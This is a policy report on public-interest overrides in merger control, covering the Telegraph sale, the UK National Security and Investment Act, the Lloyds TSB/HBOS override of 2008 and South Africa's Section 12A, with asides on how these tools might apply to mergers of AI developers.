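RedBird IMI, a joint venture between an American investment firm and the Abu Dhabi fund IMI, tried to buy the Telegraph newspapers in 2023. Lucy Frazer, then culture secretary, issued a notice on 30 November and a second in January 2024 after the buyers restructured the deal. While she was considering the reports, the government moved to ban foreign states from owning British newspapers, and RedBird IMI withdrew. The minister now has a duty to intervene, rather than just the discretion to do so, if she reasonably suspects that a merger would give a foreign state power over a newspaper, according to a letter from the culture department, DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of the Telegraph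 Media Group Holdings Limited by Axel Springer* (2026).

The same technique could give a minister general discretion over AI mergers but require her to act when, for instance, a hostile state was behind the buyer. That would protect her from lobbying in the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

The government published the regulators' reports on the RedBird IMI bid only in October 2026, about two and a half years after receiving them, when arguments over them could no longer affect the sale. Ofcom had concluded that the takeover might harm free expression in newspapers, according to LBC's *Telegraph takeover by UAE-backed group would have risked press freedom*. IMI rejected Ofcom's methods and conclusions, as reported in *Abu Dhabi's IMI rejects UK Ofcom report into Telegraph bid* (2026) in The National, which IMI owns.

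In November 2025 DMGT, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, announced a £500 million bid for the *Telegraph*. DMGT already accounted for 50.62% of the circulation of national daily newspapers, and the deal would have raised its share to 56.14%, according to The Straits Times' *UK launches public-interest, competition probe into Daily Mail-Telegraph takeover*. DMGT promised that the *Telegraph* would stay editorially independent. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, replied that DMGT would still gain the ability to align the papers' views, and that this was enough to justify an investigation.

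The CMA's *Daily Mail and General Trust plc / Telegraph Media Group merger inquiry* (2026) gives the timetable. Nandy wrote to the companies on 20 January 2026 and issued the notice on 12 February. She cited the need for enough different views in the news media and enough different owners. The CMA and Ofcom had until 10 June to report. On 19 February she made an interim order that barred DMGT from taking ownership during the review.

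On 6 March the sellers told Nandy that they intended to accept an offer from the German publisher Axel Springer instead of DMGT's, as she reported to Parliament in DCMS's *Sale of the Telegraph update* (2026). She decided on 14 April that she was not minded to intervene in the new sale. The CMA and Ofcom delivered their reports on the abandoned DMGT bid a week later, and Axel Springer completed its purchase on 30 June.

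Press Gazette's *Axel Springer given UK government approval for Telegraph takeover* gives the slow regulatory process as one reason the sellers preferred Axel Springer. A bidder has a large advantage if the minister does not intervene in its bid while a rival faces months of investigation, even if the investigation would have ended in approval. In this case the result may well have served media plurality, since Axel Springer did not own a British national newspaper. The result would be worse if a careful AI laboratory lost an auction to a careless buyer because only the careful bidder needed a review.

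### National security since 2022

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 removed national security from the Enterprise Act's list when it came into force in January 2022. Under the new Act, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. A purchase completed without the necessary approval is void. The government can also call in deals that did not require notification if it suspects a risk to national security. No minimum turnover applies, so the government could review a purchase of the laboratory with £20 million of sales.

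The responsible minister is in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. She normally has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment. She then either clears the deal or makes a final order, which can impose conditions, prohibit the purchase or unwind it.

The table draws on four law firms' summaries of the official figures for April 2025 to March 2026: Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*, Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) and a note by Katten (2026).

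| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324, of which 1,135 were mandatory |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,220 |
| Deals called in | 60, including 6 that nobody had notified |
| Cleared after a full assessment | 44 |
| Withdrawn after a call-in | 4 |
| Final orders | 9, of which 8 set conditions and 1 prohibited the deal |

The government called in fewer than one notified deal in twenty. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that British investors accounted for 52% of the call-ins. Unlike US controls on foreign investment, the Act can therefore stop a dangerous domestic buyer. The government identified 42 possible offences of completing a deal without approval. It imposed no penalties but asked the companies to show they had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

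There is no known final order against the sale of a developer of general-purpose AI models. The nine orders of 2025–26 mostly concerned advanced materials, data infrastructure and military goods. An early order, in July 2022, came closer by stopping the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company because the technology had possible military uses. The Act covers assets such as software, algorithms and trade secrets as well as companies, so the government could call in the sale or licensing of a model's weights even if the developer's ownership did not change.

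The AI category in the 2021 regulations covers companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A frontier developer would almost certainly fall within it because its models can do cyber-security work. The government consulted on revising the sectors in 2025, and in March 2026 it published a plan to limit the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems. Most companies that only use AI would no longer have to notify. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in July that the government had intended to put the revised sectors before Parliament later in the year. The change would make little difference to frontier developers, since they create AI systems.

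Section 31 of the 2021 Act contains a little-known power that can work as a permissive override. If the CMA is reviewing the same merger, the minister can direct it to act or not to act under the merger rules, if the direction is necessary and proportionate to deal with a national-security risk. In principle, she could save a merger that the CMA was about to prohibit, but she would need to identify a specific security risk that the merger reduced. No published example has been found.

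A new AI ground in Section 58 would therefore add little to the government's power to block the sale of a British laboratory. It would add more where the danger did not concern national security, or where a minister wanted an open procedure for weighing a merger's safety benefits against its harm to competition. The security reviews are much less open, as the government publishes nothing about most of them. Both Acts apply only when someone acquires a business, an asset or influence over one. Developers that want to pause together and stay independent would have to rely on the exclusion orders that UK law provides for agreements.

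## Lloyds TSB and HBOS, an override decided in a crisis

In 2008 a UK minister let Lloyds TSB take over its rival HBOS, although the competition authority had found that the merger might substantially reduce competition in British banking. He decided that the stability of the financial system mattered more. This appears to be the only merger that a minister has cleared under the Enterprise Act despite such a finding. The government had good reason to support the takeover in September, but its case for clearing the merger without conditions was weaker by the end of October.

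HBOS was Britain's largest mortgage lender. Customers' deposits funded £258 billion of its £681 billion balance sheet, and it borrowed about as much again from financial markets. After the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in mid-September, lenders became much less willing to lend to it. Lloyds TSB depended less on market borrowing and had made fewer risky loans.

### Six weeks from announcement to clearance

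At the time, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) and the Competition Commission shared the work of reviewing mergers. The CMA later replaced both. The OFT investigated first, and the Competition Commission carried out a second investigation if a minister referred the case.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2008 | The banks announce the takeover, worth about £12 billion. The business secretary, John Hutton, issues an intervention notice on financial stability |
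| 8 October | The government announces a £500 billion rescue package for banks |
| 13 October | The government offers capital to the merged bank, and Lloyds TSB cuts its offer for HBOS |
| 24 October | The new financial-stability ground takes effect, and the OFT reports |
| 31 October | Hutton's successor, Peter Mandelson, clears the merger |
| 19 November | Lloyds TSB's shareholders approve it |
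| 28 November | The Merger Action Group challenges the clearance |
| 10 December | The Competition Appeal Tribunal dismisses the challenge |
| 12 December | HBOS's shareholders approve the merger |
| January 2009 | The merger takes effect |

Lloyds TSB had made its offer conditional on the minister not referring the merger to the Competition Commission. A referral would have meant months of delay and allowed Lloyds TSB to withdraw, so Mandelson had to rely on a five-week investigation of two of the country's largest banks.

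### The threat to competition

The Office of Fair Trading's *Anticipated acquisition by Lloyds TSB plc of HBOS plc* (2008) identified three markets of concern. It gives some market shares only as ranges.

| Market | Combined share | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Personal current accounts, Great Britain | 33%, including 14 points from HBOS | The market leader would absorb an important challenger |
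| Personal current accounts, Scotland | 40–50% | The same, with a stronger effect |
| Banking for small and medium-sized businesses, Scotland | 40–50% | Two banks would dominate the market |
| Mortgages, Great Britain | 20–30% | The largest and third-largest lenders would combine |

The concern about current accounts came from customers' reluctance to switch banks. A bank that offers better terms to attract new customers usually has to offer them to existing customers too. The more existing customers it has, the more this costs, so a large bank often earns more by keeping its terms poor. The merger would give Lloyds TSB millions more customers who were unlikely to leave, so it would have less reason to compete for new ones.

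HBOS had also been one of two main challengers to the four biggest banks. Its share of newly opened accounts was consistently higher than its share of existing ones, and several competitors said they lost more customers to it than to any other bank.

At this stage, the Office of Fair Trading needed to find only a realistic prospect of harm, which could be less than a 50% chance. It wrote that the Competition Commission might well reach a different view of current accounts and small-business banking after a full investigation. Its concerns about mortgages were more marginal, but it noted that wrongly clearing a merger in such an important market would be very harmful.

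### What would have happened to HBOS otherwise

Both banks argued that comparing the merger with the healthy HBOS of 2007 made no sense. The OFT agreed and considered what might realistically have happened without the merger.

HBOS might have collapsed, so the banks asked the OFT to apply the failing-firm defence flexibly. The OFT refused because the government would never have let such an important bank fail. That reasoning makes the defence least useful to the companies whose failure would do the most damage, since everyone expects the state to rescue them.

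HBOS said that no bank other than Lloyds TSB was likely to buy it, because Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Barclays were busy with other acquisitions, HSBC would have been uninterested or too slow, and no foreign bank could have moved fast enough. The Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, confirmed that there were no other credible bidders.

The OFT thought the most realistic alternative to the merger was that the government would support HBOS, probably by buying some or all of its shares. Once markets recovered, the government would have withdrawn its support or sold HBOS to a buyer that did not already compete with it. HBOS might have been weaker for a time, but customers would eventually have had an independent challenger again.

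The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority all preferred the merger. The Bank of England argued that the announcement had already halted the loss of confidence in HBOS, and that avoidable delay could damage confidence in the wider rescue. The Financial Services Authority thought a private buyer was the best way to protect stability and that Lloyds TSB was best placed to act quickly. The Treasury expected the merged bank to have better assets, a broader business and less need to borrow from markets.

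By the time Mandelson decided, the October rescue had changed his options. The government had offered £37 billion of capital, of which £17 billion was for Lloyds TSB and HBOS. The rest was for RBS, which did not have to merge to get it. HBOS would get its £11.5 billion share only if the takeover went ahead. The Treasury warned HBOS not to expect the same terms if it stayed independent, but also said it would do whatever was necessary to maintain financial stability.

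The government was therefore arguing that HBOS needed the merger while also deciding how much help HBOS would get without it. Alex Salmond, Scotland's first minister, asked for the change in circumstances to be taken into account. Consumer Focus, a consumer body, accepted that a long investigation would be against the public interest, but thought supporting an independent HBOS might have been better.

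Defenders of the merger might reply that nobody could be sure the rescue capital alone would be enough. The three authorities told Mandelson that the capital and the merger were complementary, and if the takeover had collapsed in November, lenders might have concluded that Lloyds TSB had found something terrible in HBOS's accounts. This is a reasonable argument for letting the merger proceed. But the government had another way to keep a large bank open, which it used for RBS, and the published documents do not explain convincingly why it would not have worked for HBOS.

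### The challenge from Scotland

The Merger Action Group had six named members, all of whom lived in Scotland and banked with HBOS. One also owned HBOS shares. Davies, who represented Lloyds TSB in the case, and Blakely describe them as a handful of Scottish businessmen who formed the group to bring the challenge. Rodger (2009), in *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State for BERR*, connects the case with concerns about outside control of the Scottish economy.

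The group argued that the government had decided the outcome before Mandelson considered it. On the day of the announcement, the chancellor, Alistair Darling, told BBC radio, "We have made a decision that we will waive the competition requirements". He added that the decision would not be revisited. Darling had no power to waive the requirements, because the Enterprise Act gives that decision to the business secretary.

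In *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State* (2008), the Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that the government strongly favoured the merger and wanted to do everything it could to help. But the Merger Action Group also had to show that Mandelson had let his colleagues decide for him. A senior official gave undisputed evidence that Mandelson had considered the OFT's findings, spoken to its chief executive and received advice on whether the rescue had made the merger unnecessary. Mandelson had also told the House of Lords that he had an open mind. The tribunal dismissed the case the day after a two-day hearing.

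This was probably the right legal result, but it is little evidence of whether the merger was a good idea, since the group did not ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to judge HBOS's finances or the merger's effect on competition. The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a minister's mind was closed, because officials can follow every step properly even when the prime minister and the chancellor have already publicly backed one outcome.

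The government and both banks argued that the group had no right to sue, because its members were no different from millions of other customers. The tribunal called the question borderline but let the group proceed, partly because nobody else had brought a challenge in time. If it had applied the test for standing more strictly, no court would have examined the decision.

### Losses, public money and later verdicts

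Lloyds announced in February 2009, less than a month after the merger took effect, that HBOS had lost about £10 billion in 2008. The final figure was £10.8 billion before tax. In March the merged bank agreed in principle that the state would insure £260 billion of its assets, most of them from HBOS. It later withdrew from the scheme and raised more capital instead, partly from the government.

The government invested a total of about £20 billion in Lloyds and at first owned about 43% of it. By the time it sold its last shares in 2017, it had received about £21 billion. That figure does not account for the cost of borrowing the money for more than eight years.

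In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of members of both Houses, blamed HBOS's failure on years of reckless lending. It found that HBOS would have become insolvent without help from taxpayers and Lloyds. The bank's corporate division alone wrote off about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011.

These findings support the defenders' view that HBOS was in serious danger, but they also weaken the case for the merger as a remedy. The authorities had wanted to join HBOS to a stronger partner, but a merger could not fix HBOS's bad loans. It moved the losses into Lloyds, which then needed more help from the state.

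Later reviews also found problems with competition. In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by the former OFT head John Vickers, called for a stronger challenger bank than the one Lloyds was planning to create by selling branches. The CMA concluded in 2016 that the older, larger banks did not have to work hard enough to win and keep customers. This is close to what the OFT had feared, but the merger cannot be the only cause, since customers had been reluctant to switch long before 2008.

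The merger's defenders can point out that HBOS stayed open, its depositors lost nothing and the feared chain of bank failures did not follow. The capital, guarantees and central bank loans all helped, so nobody can say how much of this outcome was due to the merger.

### Secret loans and secret reasons

The Bank of England began lending to HBOS in secret on 1 October 2008. The loans peaked at about £25 billion on 13 November, six days before Lloyds TSB's shareholders voted. HBOS repaid them in January 2009, and the Bank disclosed them only that November. The secrecy was defensible at the time, because news of the loans might have caused the collapse they were meant to prevent. But it kept an important fact from shareholders when they voted. The High Court held in 2019 that Lloyds should have told them about HBOS's emergency funding, but dismissed their claim for compensation because they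 could not show that the omission had caused their losses.

Outsiders also knew little about the reasons for the override. The Office of Fair Trading's *Lloyds TSB plc / HBOS plc* (2008) records that the competition report came out on the same day as Mandelson's decision, when it was too late to comment on the findings. The published version of the Treasury's evidence dismisses the other options in one sentence, "The alternatives do not meet these objectives as well," and omits the detailed reasons.

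If an AI case needed similar secrecy, the minister could keep a full record, let an independent reviewer read it immediately, and publish it once the danger had passed.

### No conditions and no easy way back

Mandelson cleared the merger without conditions on competition. *Mandelson seals HBOS/Lloyds deal* reports that he asked the OFT to keep the markets under review, which did not oblige the merged bank to do anything. He had already told the Lords that he did not envisage a formal review after one, two or three years. As a condition of the public capital, the government did require the bank to maintain lending to homeowners and small businesses for three years, but this did not replace HBOS as a competitor.

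Others had suggested conditions. The editor of *The Scotsman* wanted the OFT to consider branch sales, and the consumer group Which? asked for binding undertakings or continuing scrutiny. One insurer argued that Mandelson should allow no more harm to competition than stability required. Lloyds TSB offered no undertakings and warned that it might withdraw if the government imposed terms it could not accept. The OFT thought suitable sales would have been difficult to arrange but might have been possible with more time and more cooperation from the banks.

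The banks also argued that a minister may accept undertakings only if he would otherwise refer the merger. On that reading, once Mandelson decided that stability outweighed the harm to competition, he lost the power to reduce that harm. A better law would let a minister approve a merger for its main benefit and still require the companies to limit the harm to competition.

The most important remedy came later, from outside merger control. In November 2009 the European Commission approved the public support for Lloyds under EU state-aid rules, on condition that the bank sold at least 600 branches that together held 4.6% of the current-account market. HBOS had held about 14%, so the sale would restore roughly a third of its share to a competitor. Lloyds would probably not have had to sell the branches if it had managed without public money.

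A planned sale of the branches to the Co-operative Bank's parent group collapsed in 2013, so Lloyds turned them into a separate bank, TSB, and listed it on the stock market in 2014. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the following year and agreed in 2025 to sell it to Santander, which already owned a large British bank.

If Lloyds TSB had been allowed to fund HBOS at once but had to keep part of its branch network ready for sale, the merger could have been reviewed in calmer markets, and Mandelson might have had more choice later. Lloyds TSB might have refused, and keeping the branches separate would have delayed some of its savings. In a merger of AI developers, such a condition would have to apply from the first day, because engineers who learn how a rival's model works can't be made to forget it, even if the company could still sell branches years later.

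## How South Africa tests every merger against public-interest criteria

South African officials ask whether each merger they review would harm competition and, separately, whether public-interest grounds justify it. A merger can fail the public-interest test even if it passes the competition test. Officials mostly use the public-interest test to obtain conditions, such as a freeze on layoffs or a shareholding for workers, which companies accept to complete the deal. Companies have made many such promises, but there is little independent evidence on how much the promises changed what the companies would have done anyway.

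### The two questions in Section 12A

Section 12A of the Competition Act of 1998 sets out the test. Officials first decide whether a merger is likely to prevent or lessen competition substantially. If it is, they consider whether gains in technology or efficiency would outweigh the loss, counting only gains that the companies probably could not achieve separately. Whatever they conclude about competition, they must then decide whether "substantial public interest grounds" justify the merger.

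Section 12A is therefore both a permissive and a blocking override. Suppose the only two brickworks in a remote district want to merge. Builders would pay more for bricks, but officials might allow the merger if it saved several hundred jobs. If instead an investor from outside the industry bought one brickworks and planned to replace half its staff with machines, builders would pay no more, but officials could still demand a limit on the job cuts.

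The Act lists five public-interest grounds. The Competition Commission investigates mergers, and its *Revised Public Interest Guidelines Relating to Merger Control* (2024) explain how it is likely to apply each ground.

| Ground | What the Commission considers | Remedies it may ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A particular industrial sector or region | Local production, pollution, a company's importance to its area | Investment beyond existing plans, purchases from local suppliers |
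| Employment | How many workers would lose their jobs, their skills and their chances of finding other work | No job losses for at least three years, money for retraining |
| Small and medium businesses, and firms that historically disadvantaged people own or control | Access to supplies, customers and finance | A fund to develop suppliers |
| The ability of national industries to compete abroad | Whether the companies could grow large enough without merging | Investment, new products, more exports |
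| A wider spread of ownership, especially among historically disadvantaged people and workers | Who owns the companies before and after the merger | A workers' scheme with at least 5–10% of the shares, or the sale of at least 5–25% to historically disadvantaged people |

Historically disadvantaged people are, broadly, those who suffered from racial discrimination before South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 took effect.

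None of the five grounds mentions safety. The first is the broadest, and since the Commission reads it to cover pollution, it might also cover an AI model that could help someone attack a region's power stations. But Coetser and Diniso explain in *Evaluating the public interest effects of a merger* that the Competition Appeal Court treats the five grounds as a closed list. Anyone who copied Section 12A to address AI risk would need to add a sixth ground for safety.

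### What the 2018 amendments changed

The original Act had four grounds. The Competition Amendment Act of 2018, which the president signed in February 2019, added wider ownership as the fifth. It also broadened the ground on small businesses from a merger's effect on their ability to "become competitive" to its effect on their ability to effectively enter a market, take part in it or expand.

The amendments also made clear that the competition and public-interest questions have equal status. Officials had already attached conditions to mergers that posed no threat to competition, but the old wording could be read as making the public interest secondary.

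Parliament was concerned that a few companies dominated many South African markets, and that white people still owned a disproportionate share of the economy because apartheid had kept other South Africans out of much of it. Merger review gives the state an unusual opportunity to change this, because the companies need its approval and are already rearranging their ownership.

### How a case runs, and where the minister comes in

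Companies do not normally have to report small mergers. The government raised the financial thresholds for reporting on 1 May 2026, according to Bizcommunity's *Higher thresholds, broader scope*. The Commission decides intermediate mergers, and companies can ask the Competition Tribunal to reconsider its decisions. For large mergers, the Commission makes a recommendation and the Tribunal decides after a hearing.

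Appeals from the Tribunal go to the Competition Appeal Court, which can confirm, amend or set aside the Tribunal's decision (Currency, *One last hurdle for Vodacom + Maziv*, 2025). Some cases go on to the Constitutional Court. Trade unions can take part from the start, because the merging companies must give them a copy of the merger notice.

The minister of trade, industry and competition may also take part, but only on public-interest grounds. The minister can submit evidence, argue for conditions and appeal, but cannot decide the case. German and British ministers can approve a merger themselves, while the South African minister has to persuade the Commission or a panel that also hears the other side.

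This makes political pressure easier to see but doesn't remove it. Mondaq's *Politics Of The Deal* points out that the law gives a sitting politician a formal role in individual transactions. Companies know the minister can oppose them at a hearing and then appeal, so they have good reason to agree terms with the ministry beforehand, in talks that are not public.

Section 18A, also added by the 2018 amendments, would give the executive a veto over purchases by foreign companies. A committee of ministers and officials appointed by the president would review these purchases for risks to national security, and the competition authorities could not approve a deal if the committee objected. The government left Section 18A out when it brought most of the amendments into force in 2019. Mondaq describes the review as if it were operating, but no proclamation bringing it into force has been found,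 so companies should check its status. Even if it is in force, the section covers only foreign buyers and could not be used to block a dangerous South African one.

### Walmart and Massmart

In 2010 the American retailer Walmart offered to buy 51% of Massmart, a South African group of discount and wholesale stores. Walmart had no stores in the country, so the merger would not remove a competitor. Shoppers could also expect lower prices. The Commission recommended approval without conditions.

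Trade unions and three government departments wanted conditions on Walmart's merger with Massmart. They feared that Walmart would use its global supply network to replace South African goods with cheaper imports, and that workers would lose their jobs or bargaining rights. The companies offered several undertakings, and the Tribunal made them conditions when it approved the merger in May 2011. Massmart could not make merger-related layoffs for two years, had to honour existing union agreements, and had to spend R100 million over three years helping local suppliers. The Tribunal did not impose a quota for local purchases.

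The ministers and the main union took the case to the Competition Appeal Court. In 2012 the court upheld the merger but ordered Massmart to reinstate 503 workers it had laid off in 2010, before the companies announced the deal. The court thought the layoffs were probably connected with the merger, since a company may cut staff to make itself more attractive to a buyer.

The Commission now takes a similar approach in its guidelines. It presumes that any layoffs between the first merger talks and one year after completion result from the merger, unless the companies prove otherwise. An AI clause could include the same kind of presumption, because a laboratory might dismiss its safety researchers shortly before a sale and let the buyer say that it had made no cuts.

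The court also asked three economists how small suppliers could best benefit from Walmart's arrival. One of them was Joseph Stiglitz, whom the ministers nominated. The experts disagreed about how much money this would take, and the court increased the fund to at least R200 million over five years.

The overall benefit of the conditions is hard to judge. The 503 workers clearly benefited, since they got their jobs back. The fund gave some suppliers money and training, but no independent study has been found that compares them with similar suppliers outside the scheme. The promise on layoffs expired in 2013. In January 2020 Massmart announced plans to close 34 stores, which put about 1,440 jobs at risk. The closures came long after the merger and followed heavy losses, so they do not show that Walmart broke its promise, but they do show that a two-year freeze on layoffs is weak evidence of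 a company's effect on employment.

### Burger King

In 2021, Grand Parade Investments, a mainly black-owned company, agreed to sell Burger King's South African restaurants to a private equity fund. The Commission found no competition problem, but it prohibited the sale in June because ownership by historically disadvantaged people would have fallen from 68% to zero (Steyn, *Recent Competition Tribunal Case clarifies approach to ownership conditions*).

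This was the first time the Commission had prohibited a merger on public-interest grounds alone. The companies asked the Tribunal to reconsider but settled with the Commission before a full hearing. The Tribunal approved the revised deal in September. A workers' share scheme would receive an effective 5% interest, and the buyer promised to invest R500 million, open at least 60 more restaurants and hire at least 1,250 more historically disadvantaged people.

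In the settlement, the Commission accepted jobs and investment in place of most of the ownership it had set out to protect. Many people would consider this a good exchange, especially in a country with very high unemployment, but the buyer may have planned to open many of those restaurants anyway. No public account has been found of how many opened because of the conditions.

The prohibition also created a problem for the sellers. The law aims to help black South Africans own businesses, and part of the value of owning a business is being able to sell it. If black shareholders can sell only to other black investors or to a buyer willing to accept costly conditions, they will probably get a lower price. This objection, which Steyn makes, is the best argument against applying the ownership ground mechanically.

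### Vodacom and Maziv

Vodacom, South Africa's largest mobile operator, announced in November 2021 that it would buy 30% of Maziv, with an option to raise its stake to 40%. Maziv owns Vumatel, the largest provider of fibre connections to homes, and Dark Fibre Africa, which leases fibre cable that other operators run with their own equipment. Dark Fibre Africa had more than 80% of its national market.

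The Commission recommended prohibiting the merger in August 2023, and the Tribunal agreed in October 2024. The Tribunal's reasons, released in March 2025, relied heavily on the companies' own strategy papers (Competition Tribunal, 2025). These showed that Maziv's owners feared Vodacom would build a rival network and start a national price war. The merger would end that threat and give Vodacom an interest in a supplier its competitors depended on.

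The companies made large public-interest promises, and the Tribunal checked whether each depended on the merger.

| Promise | What the Tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Vodacom would invest R60 billion over five years | Vodacom had planned to spend this anyway, as its chief executive conceded |
| Maziv would lay fibre past a million homes in poorer areas | Competitors would reach many of these areas anyway, so only homes in the poorest areas counted |
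| Schools, clinics and police stations would get connections | Licence terms and an earlier merger condition already required much of this |
| Maziv would create or enable 10,000 job opportunities | Maziv had not committed to any number of direct jobs, and indirect ones are hard to measure |
| Maziv would put R300 million into a fund for small suppliers | A real benefit, but trivial for a company of its size |
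| Workers would receive payments through a "phantom" share scheme | A benefit to workers, but it gave them no shares |

The Tribunal then weighed the remaining benefits against the harm. The main benefits would end after five years, but the loss of competition would last as long as Vodacom kept its stake. The Tribunal concluded that the merger would help some households and small firms but leave millions of internet users worse off. It also noted that Maziv had promised only to run fibre past the homes, without saying what a connection would cost.

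The companies and the minister appealed. In July 2025, before the hearing, the Commission dropped its opposition in return for better conditions (Daily Maverick, *How Vodacom and Maziv convinced everyone they had changed*, 2025). Maziv would spend at least R12 billion over five years, R9 billion of it on new fibre, and at least 350,000 of the million homes would be in the poorest areas. It also had to fund a connection for every home on the new routes that wanted one on the prevailing terms. Vodacom could not hold more than 34.9% of Maziv without the Commission's consent, and Maziv could not raise the price of its cheapest home packages for two years.

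The Competition Appeal Court allowed the merger on these terms in August. According to Coetser and Diniso, the court found that the Tribunal had made two errors. The Tribunal had misread some of the strategy papers and so wrongly concluded that many of the promised benefits would arrive without the merger. It had also tried to fit promises that helped consumers into the five public-interest grounds instead of considering them as part of the competition question.

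The court's first point is debatable. A witness from Dark Fibre Africa had said that finding another investor would take at least three years and might fail. But the Tribunal had evidence that several competitors were already trying to be first into poorer areas. The court and the Tribunal reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence about what would happen without the merger. Estimates of the harm also differed widely, with the companies saying that only 2,000 to 7,500 wealthier homes would lose competition, while the Tribunal had counted the effect on everyone who buys data.

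The new conditions were clearly better than the old ones, particularly the duty to pay for connections, but the main investment promises still last only five years, while the merger is permanent. The same problem would arise if an AI developer bought its closest rival and promised five years of careful testing, since its models might be more dangerous in the sixth year than in the first.

ICASA, the telecoms regulator, issued the amended licences on 21 November 2025, four years after Vodacom announced the deal. The Tribunal's hearing alone lasted 26 days and involved 19 witnesses, though most of the dispute was about competition.

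### The 2026 ruling on who may take part

An important merger ruling in 2026 concerned outsiders who want to join a case. Lewis, a furniture retailer, objected to a merger between two of its competitors, and the Tribunal let it take part. The Competition Appeal Court overturned that decision in October 2025 after the merging companies argued that Lewis had no unique information and would cause delay. On 30 January 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously for Lewis.

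Lewis had explained how this merger would harm competition and had supplied supporting maps and data. That was enough for it to be heard, according to Deneys' *merger control update on test for intervention in large merger proceedings*. The Tribunal does not have to decide whether an outsider is right before hearing it, and the appeal court should be slow to interfere with the Tribunal's choice.

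But the Tribunal had let Lewis, a furniture retailer, speak only on certain competition issues and had refused to hear it on the public interest. The Constitutional Court confirmed that the Tribunal may limit an outsider's role like this. That is sensible enough for a retailer with no special knowledge of employment policy. The same limit would work badly in an AI case if independent researchers knew the most about a model's dangers. A safety clause should let them take part in the public-interest part of the case, subject to the same requirement that they bring evidence.

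### The evidence on results

Most of the figures on the system's results come from the Competition Commission, which has an interest in showing that its work succeeds. It told a UN meeting in 2024 that merger conditions had produced public-interest outcomes worth about R178 billion (roughly $10 billion) between January 2019 and March 2024.

That total is hard to interpret because it combines several kinds of outcome, and the Commission's paper does not show how much of the money the companies would have spent without the conditions. The Vodacom case shows how much this can matter. Vodacom had planned to invest R60 billion anyway, which equals about a third of the Commission's five-year total, but officials who simply added up promises would have counted it as a benefit.

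The Commission's figures on its workload are more straightforward.

| | Before the amendments | By mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers approved with conditions | About 12% | 38% |
| Mergers that the Commission classed as complex | About 44% | More than 80% |

The Commission receives 300 to 400 notifications a year, so the first row implies an increase from around 40 conditional approvals to between 110 and 150. Some of these conditions protect competition, but the Commission gives the new ownership ground as the main reason for the increase. It was monitoring at least 480 active conditions in 2024 and said it was looking for ways to cope.

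Individual deals show which commitments companies now expect to make. The Commission found that the French broadcaster Canal+ was unlikely to harm competition by buying MultiChoice, a South African pay-television company, but it still recommended conditions, which its spokesman describes in *Preserving local jobs is important for the Competition Commission* (Makunga, 2026). Canal+ agreed to freeze layoffs for three years, spend money on local programmes, and ensure that historically disadvantaged people and workers own most of the company that holds the broadcasting licence. *MTN's R36bn IHS takeover gets Competition Commission nod* (Patel, 2026) reports similar conditions on jobs and ownership for the mobile group MTN's purchase of the IHS shares it did not already own.

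The Commission checks on companies afterwards. In late 2025, the press reported allegations about a message to MultiChoice's suppliers concerning their invoices. The Commission investigated, and Makunga writes that Canal+ has since corrected its conduct. But this is one case, described by the Commission's spokesman, and no independent figure has been found for how many companies keep their promises.

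Some conditions are much easier to check than others. When the brewer Heineken bought the drinks company Distell, it had to sell its Strongbow cider business in South Africa to a buyer controlled by historically disadvantaged people. Cider House, which was 67% owned by such people, bought the business in 2023. The sale created a competitor and widened ownership, and officials could see that it had happened. Most public-interest conditions, including the Commission's own, are promises about conduct, which are hard to monitor and depend on the companies' cooperation. The Commission says it prefers sales like Strongbow's for that reason.

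Worker share schemes fall in between. Officials can easily confirm that a scheme exists, but it may pay workers very little if the company must first repay the money it used to buy the shares. HSF Kramer's *South African Competition Law Updates* (2026) lists a Commission impact study of these schemes among the year's developments. An outside study that tracked what workers received would be more convincing.

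There is even less evidence on how much investment the rules deter. Mondaq cites a 2025 statement by the US State Department that investors see the Commission as increasingly activist. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* advises foreign buyers to expect tough public-interest negotiations alongside the competition review. These sources report the opinions of investors and their advisers but do not show how many deals the rules prevented. South Africa's slow growth and unreliable infrastructure would have discouraged some buyers anyway, and no study that separates these causes has been found.

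### The Tulbagh cannery

A dispute over a fruit cannery is now testing what happens when a company appears to have withheld information. The food company Premier bought Rhodes Food Group (RFG) in 2026. The Tribunal approved the merger on condition that Premier not lay off workers because of it for three years. Four months after completing the purchase, Premier announced it would close RFG's cannery in Tulbagh, in the Western Cape.

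Unions complained, and the Commission investigated. On 6 October 2026 it asked the Tribunal to revoke its approval of the merger, alleging that the companies were already considering closing the Tulbagh fruit cannery during the review and did not disclose it. The Citizen's *Premier Foods hits back at Competition Commission's claims* (2026) reports that the cannery is thought to be one of two in the country, so its closure would leave a monopoly. If the Commission is right, the omission affected its assessment of competition as well as jobs.

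Premier denies that it withheld information or misled anyone. It blames the closure on weak world demand, rising costs and American tariffs, and says it has discussed the possible closure with the Commission since July.

The wording of the condition may help Premier. The Tribunal's order presumes that any layoffs within the three years result from the merger, but it exempts layoffs for operational reasons unrelated to the merger. Such an exemption is hard to avoid, because no company can promise to keep a factory open whatever happens to its market. But it means the presumption protects workers only if officials can find out what managers were planning and when. The Commission has therefore concentrated on disclosure, which seems the stronger argument.

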